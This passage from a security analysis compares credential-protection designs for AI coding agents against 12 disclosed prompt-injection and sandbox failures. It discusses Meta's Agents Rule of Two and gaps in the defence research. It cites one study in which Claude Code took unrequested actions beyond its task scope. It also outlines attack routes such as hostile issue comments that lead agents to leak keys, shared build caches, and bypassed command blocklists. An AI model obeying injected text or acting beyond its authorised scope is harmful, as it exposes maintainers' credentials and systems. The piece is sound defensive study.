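"Stopped" means the harm could not have happened by the published route, and "narrowed" means some of it still could have. Nine of the 48 cells are marked "reported" because their results come from the published account. The other 39 are inferences from the published cause.

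| Case | Scrubbing | Isolation alone | Isolation with a broker | Dual-model design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's Read tool | Not stopped (reported): the tool ran outside the scrub | Not stopped: the key is inside too | Stopped: no key to read | Stopped: an issue can't request a file |
| Comment and Control | Narrowed (reported): an attack bypassed Copilot's filter | Not stopped: the keys are inside and can leave through GitHub | Stopped: no keys to read | Stopped: a comment can't request a command |
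| Bot that proposed hostile code | Not stopped: it needed no secret | Not stopped: its tools allowed this | Not stopped: the request was a permitted one | Narrowed: the text can still shape the page |
| Claude Code's project loading | Not stopped: the harness itself was at fault | Narrowed: the boundary limits the code and its network access | Narrowed: the key is safe, but project data isn't | Not stopped: the flaw was not in the model's plan |
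| Vercel's network filter | Narrowed: fewer secrets to send | Not stopped (reported): the filter failed | Narrowed: other data can leave | Narrowed: untrusted code can still use the gap |
| Cowork file upload | Not stopped: the files were not credentials | Not stopped (reported): the destination was approved | Narrowed: it must also reject other accounts' keys | Stopped: a file can't request an upload |
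| Cowork on a Mac | Not stopped: the keys were in host files | Not stopped (reported): the host's disk was connected | Not stopped: keys on the host were readable | Narrowed: untrusted code can still attack |
| AgentCore's metadata service | Not stopped: the credentials weren't in the environment | Not stopped (reported): the service supplied them inside | Not stopped: the machine keeps its role | Narrowed: untrusted code can still ask for them |
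| Pillar's file findings | Not stopped: host programs ran the files | Not stopped (reported): the folder was shared | Not stopped: host programs have their own access | Narrowed: text can still shape a file |
| Pillar's Docker and macOS findings | Not stopped: they needed no secret | Not stopped (reported): the sandbox left them reachable | Not stopped: the same gap remains | Narrowed: untrusted code can still use them |
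| Cline's build cache | Not stopped: the publishing tokens were in another job | Not stopped: the jobs shared a cache | Narrowed: hostile code could publish during the job | Stopped: an issue can't start a command |
| Docker's broker | Not stopped: the agent needs the key | Not stopped: the key is inside with the kit | Not stopped (reported): the broker sent it away | Not stopped: the kit chose the destination |

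Scrubbing would have stopped none of the 12 failures and narrowed two, and isolation alone would have narrowed only one. These counts understate how well both approaches work, because nobody publishes a report when scrubbing prevents a token from leaking, and half the cases are in the table because an isolation boundary failed.

A broker would have stopped two of the failures and narrowed four. A dual-model design does best, stopping four and narrowing six, but every entry in its column is an inference. Few products use these designs, so researchers have had little chance to find flaws in them. The entries also rest on the assumption that the agent can still do its job, which is doubtful for the bot that was built to carry out strangers' requests. A dual-model design would not have helped in Anthropic's internal exercise, where the employee pasted the hostile instructions into Claude Code,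 because the planning model has to read the user's prompt.

Adding a broker to a dual-model design would stop no further cases outright. The remaining cases involve a shared folder, a cloud role, an exposed local service or a faulty check, and each needs its own fix. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that the agent in their tests rarely had to break the sandbox itself.

A vendor's fix may also leave the cause in place. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google responded to Comment and Control by adding instructions to Gemini's system prompt, and Anthropic by blocking one command. Guan, who led the research, says Anthropic's review tool remains vulnerable in principle because it still has more tools than a security review needs, but Guan did not attempt a full attack after the fix. GitHub classified the weakness in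 Copilot as a known limitation of its architecture.

### The issue-sorting job under each arrangement

The same four arrangements can apply to the issue-sorting job, which holds a model key, a repository token and a package-publishing token. If a stranger files a hostile report, misusing the model key would mean making the agent do unrelated work at the maintainers' expense.

The comparison assumes that the scrub covers every tool and recognises the publishing token. The allowlist contains only the model provider and the code-hosting site. The broker uses the repository token with its full permissions. In the dual-model version, the model that reads the report can return only a label.

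| Arrangement | Model key | Repository token | Publishing token | Can be read | Can be misused | Shared cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | Read and misused | Read and misused | Read and misused | 3 | 3 | Open |
| Scrubbing | Misused | Read and misused | Neither | 1 | 2 | Open |
| Isolation alone | Read and misused | Read and misused | Read and misused | 3 | 3 | Open |
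| Isolation with a broker | Misused | Misused | Neither | 0 | 2 | Open |
| Dual-model design | Neither | Neither | Neither | 0 | 0 | Closed to the report's text |

Isolation alone does no better than no protection here, because all three credentials are inside the boundary. The agent can't publish a package from inside the boundary, since the allowlist omits the package registry. But it could reveal the publishing token in a comment, and the attacker could then use the token from another machine. Isolation also protects the rest of the runner, which this count doesn't include.

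The broker hides all three credentials but leaves two open to misuse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Narrowing the repository token would leave only the model key open to serious misuse.

The dual-model design gets zeros because the report's text can't start a command. But the credentials are still on the machine, and the agent can no longer search the code for the cause of a problem.

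In the first four rows, an attacker who can run commands can also write to the build cache. The entries under "publishing token" cover only the sorting job's own copy. The release job's token is still at risk through the cache, as it was at Cline, unless that job stops using the cache.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to choose between measures when none is enough. It adapts an older rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* warns developers against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code. Meta's version lists three properties of an agent:

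- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place.

Meta's main example is an email assistant. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without private data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

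The issue-sorting job has all three properties. Removing A would mean ignoring reports from strangers, which would defeat the job's purpose. A broker doesn't remove B, because B covers access to sensitive systems as well as secrets that the agent can read, so the maintainers would also have to restrict the repository token. They could restrict C by letting the model choose only a label, as in the dual-model version.

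Willison considers Meta's rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection. The rule covers harmful changes as well as data theft, whereas his own earlier formula, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, covers only data theft.

One objection is that an agent with only A and C can still do damage. The bot that proposed hostile code for a documentation page didn't need any private data. Meta could reply that the documentation project is a sensitive system, so the bot had B as well. That is a fair reading, but then the rule can be applied only after somebody has decided what counts as sensitive.

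That decision is difficult when connections are hidden. Cline's issue agent already broke the rule because it had an API key. If the maintainers had moved the key to a broker that allowed only harmless requests, they might have concluded that the agent lacked B, since its job could not change the code or publish a release. But the cache still connected that job to one that could publish, and the rule would have caught this only if someone had known about the connection.

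Human approval is another weak point. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, much as Anthropic found with Claude Code's approval prompts. Meta also says the rule doesn't fit some useful agents well, such as background processes where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

The rule deals only with the most serious results of prompt injection. In the hotel experiment, the comparison request came from the user, so filtering out untrusted text would not have prevented those 26 leaks. Meta says the rule does not solve excessive privileges or agents' own mistakes, among other problems, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

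### What a list of known flaws leaves out

Disclosed flaws are not a random sample of failures, and they leave out successful thefts that nobody noticed. The published accounts describe someone other than a researcher using the weakness, or trying to, in only two of the 12 cases. One is Cline, where the attacker's route is uncertain. The other is the documentation bot, where Microsoft believes the attacker was testing hostile text on a copy of the project before using it elsewhere. The other ten cases show what an attacker could do, but not how often attackers do it.

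Popular products also get more attention, so more of their flaws are recorded. Five of the 12 cases involve Anthropic's products, which doesn't show that they are less safe than others. Anthropic publishes detailed documentation, and researchers have strong reasons to examine widely used tools. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws, introduced a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated flaws in all three, and one in Codex earned $40,000. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws already reported to the vendors.

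Controlled comparisons would avoid these problems, but Rashidi's survey found none between isolation and access control. The papers on both kinds of defence also use attacks their own authors devised. None of the survey's 17 categories is specifically for credential scrubbing or dual-model designs.

Rashidi identifies other gaps that affect the table above:

- **Known bypasses.** One study tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. None of the isolation or access-control papers retested its own defence against these bypasses.
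- **Wrong policies.** The access-control papers assume that somebody has written the correct rules and ask only whether the system enforces them. The AgentCore case shows why this matters, since a cloud role with too many permissions works exactly as configured.
- **Unrequested actions.** In another study, removing a sentence that stated the authorised scope of a task raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. There was no attacker, and the agent may already have had permission for those actions. None of the access-control papers addresses this.

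Rashidi's survey was not exhaustive, and eight of its 17 categories contain a single paper, so it may have missed some comparisons. But in a separate survey, Jing and colleagues also describe the research as fragmented across attack types, applications and benchmarks. Baig and colleagues did not compare their design with a competing form of isolation either.

Rashidi proposes testing a few isolation and access-control systems against the same attacks. The attacks could come from SandboxEscapeBench or from RedCode, a set of more than 4,000 tests of risky code. Both focus on escapes and dangerous code, so a fair test of brokers and dual-model designs would also need attacks that misuse a permitted request, as in the hotel experiment. It would have to count how many ordinary tasks each design still completes.
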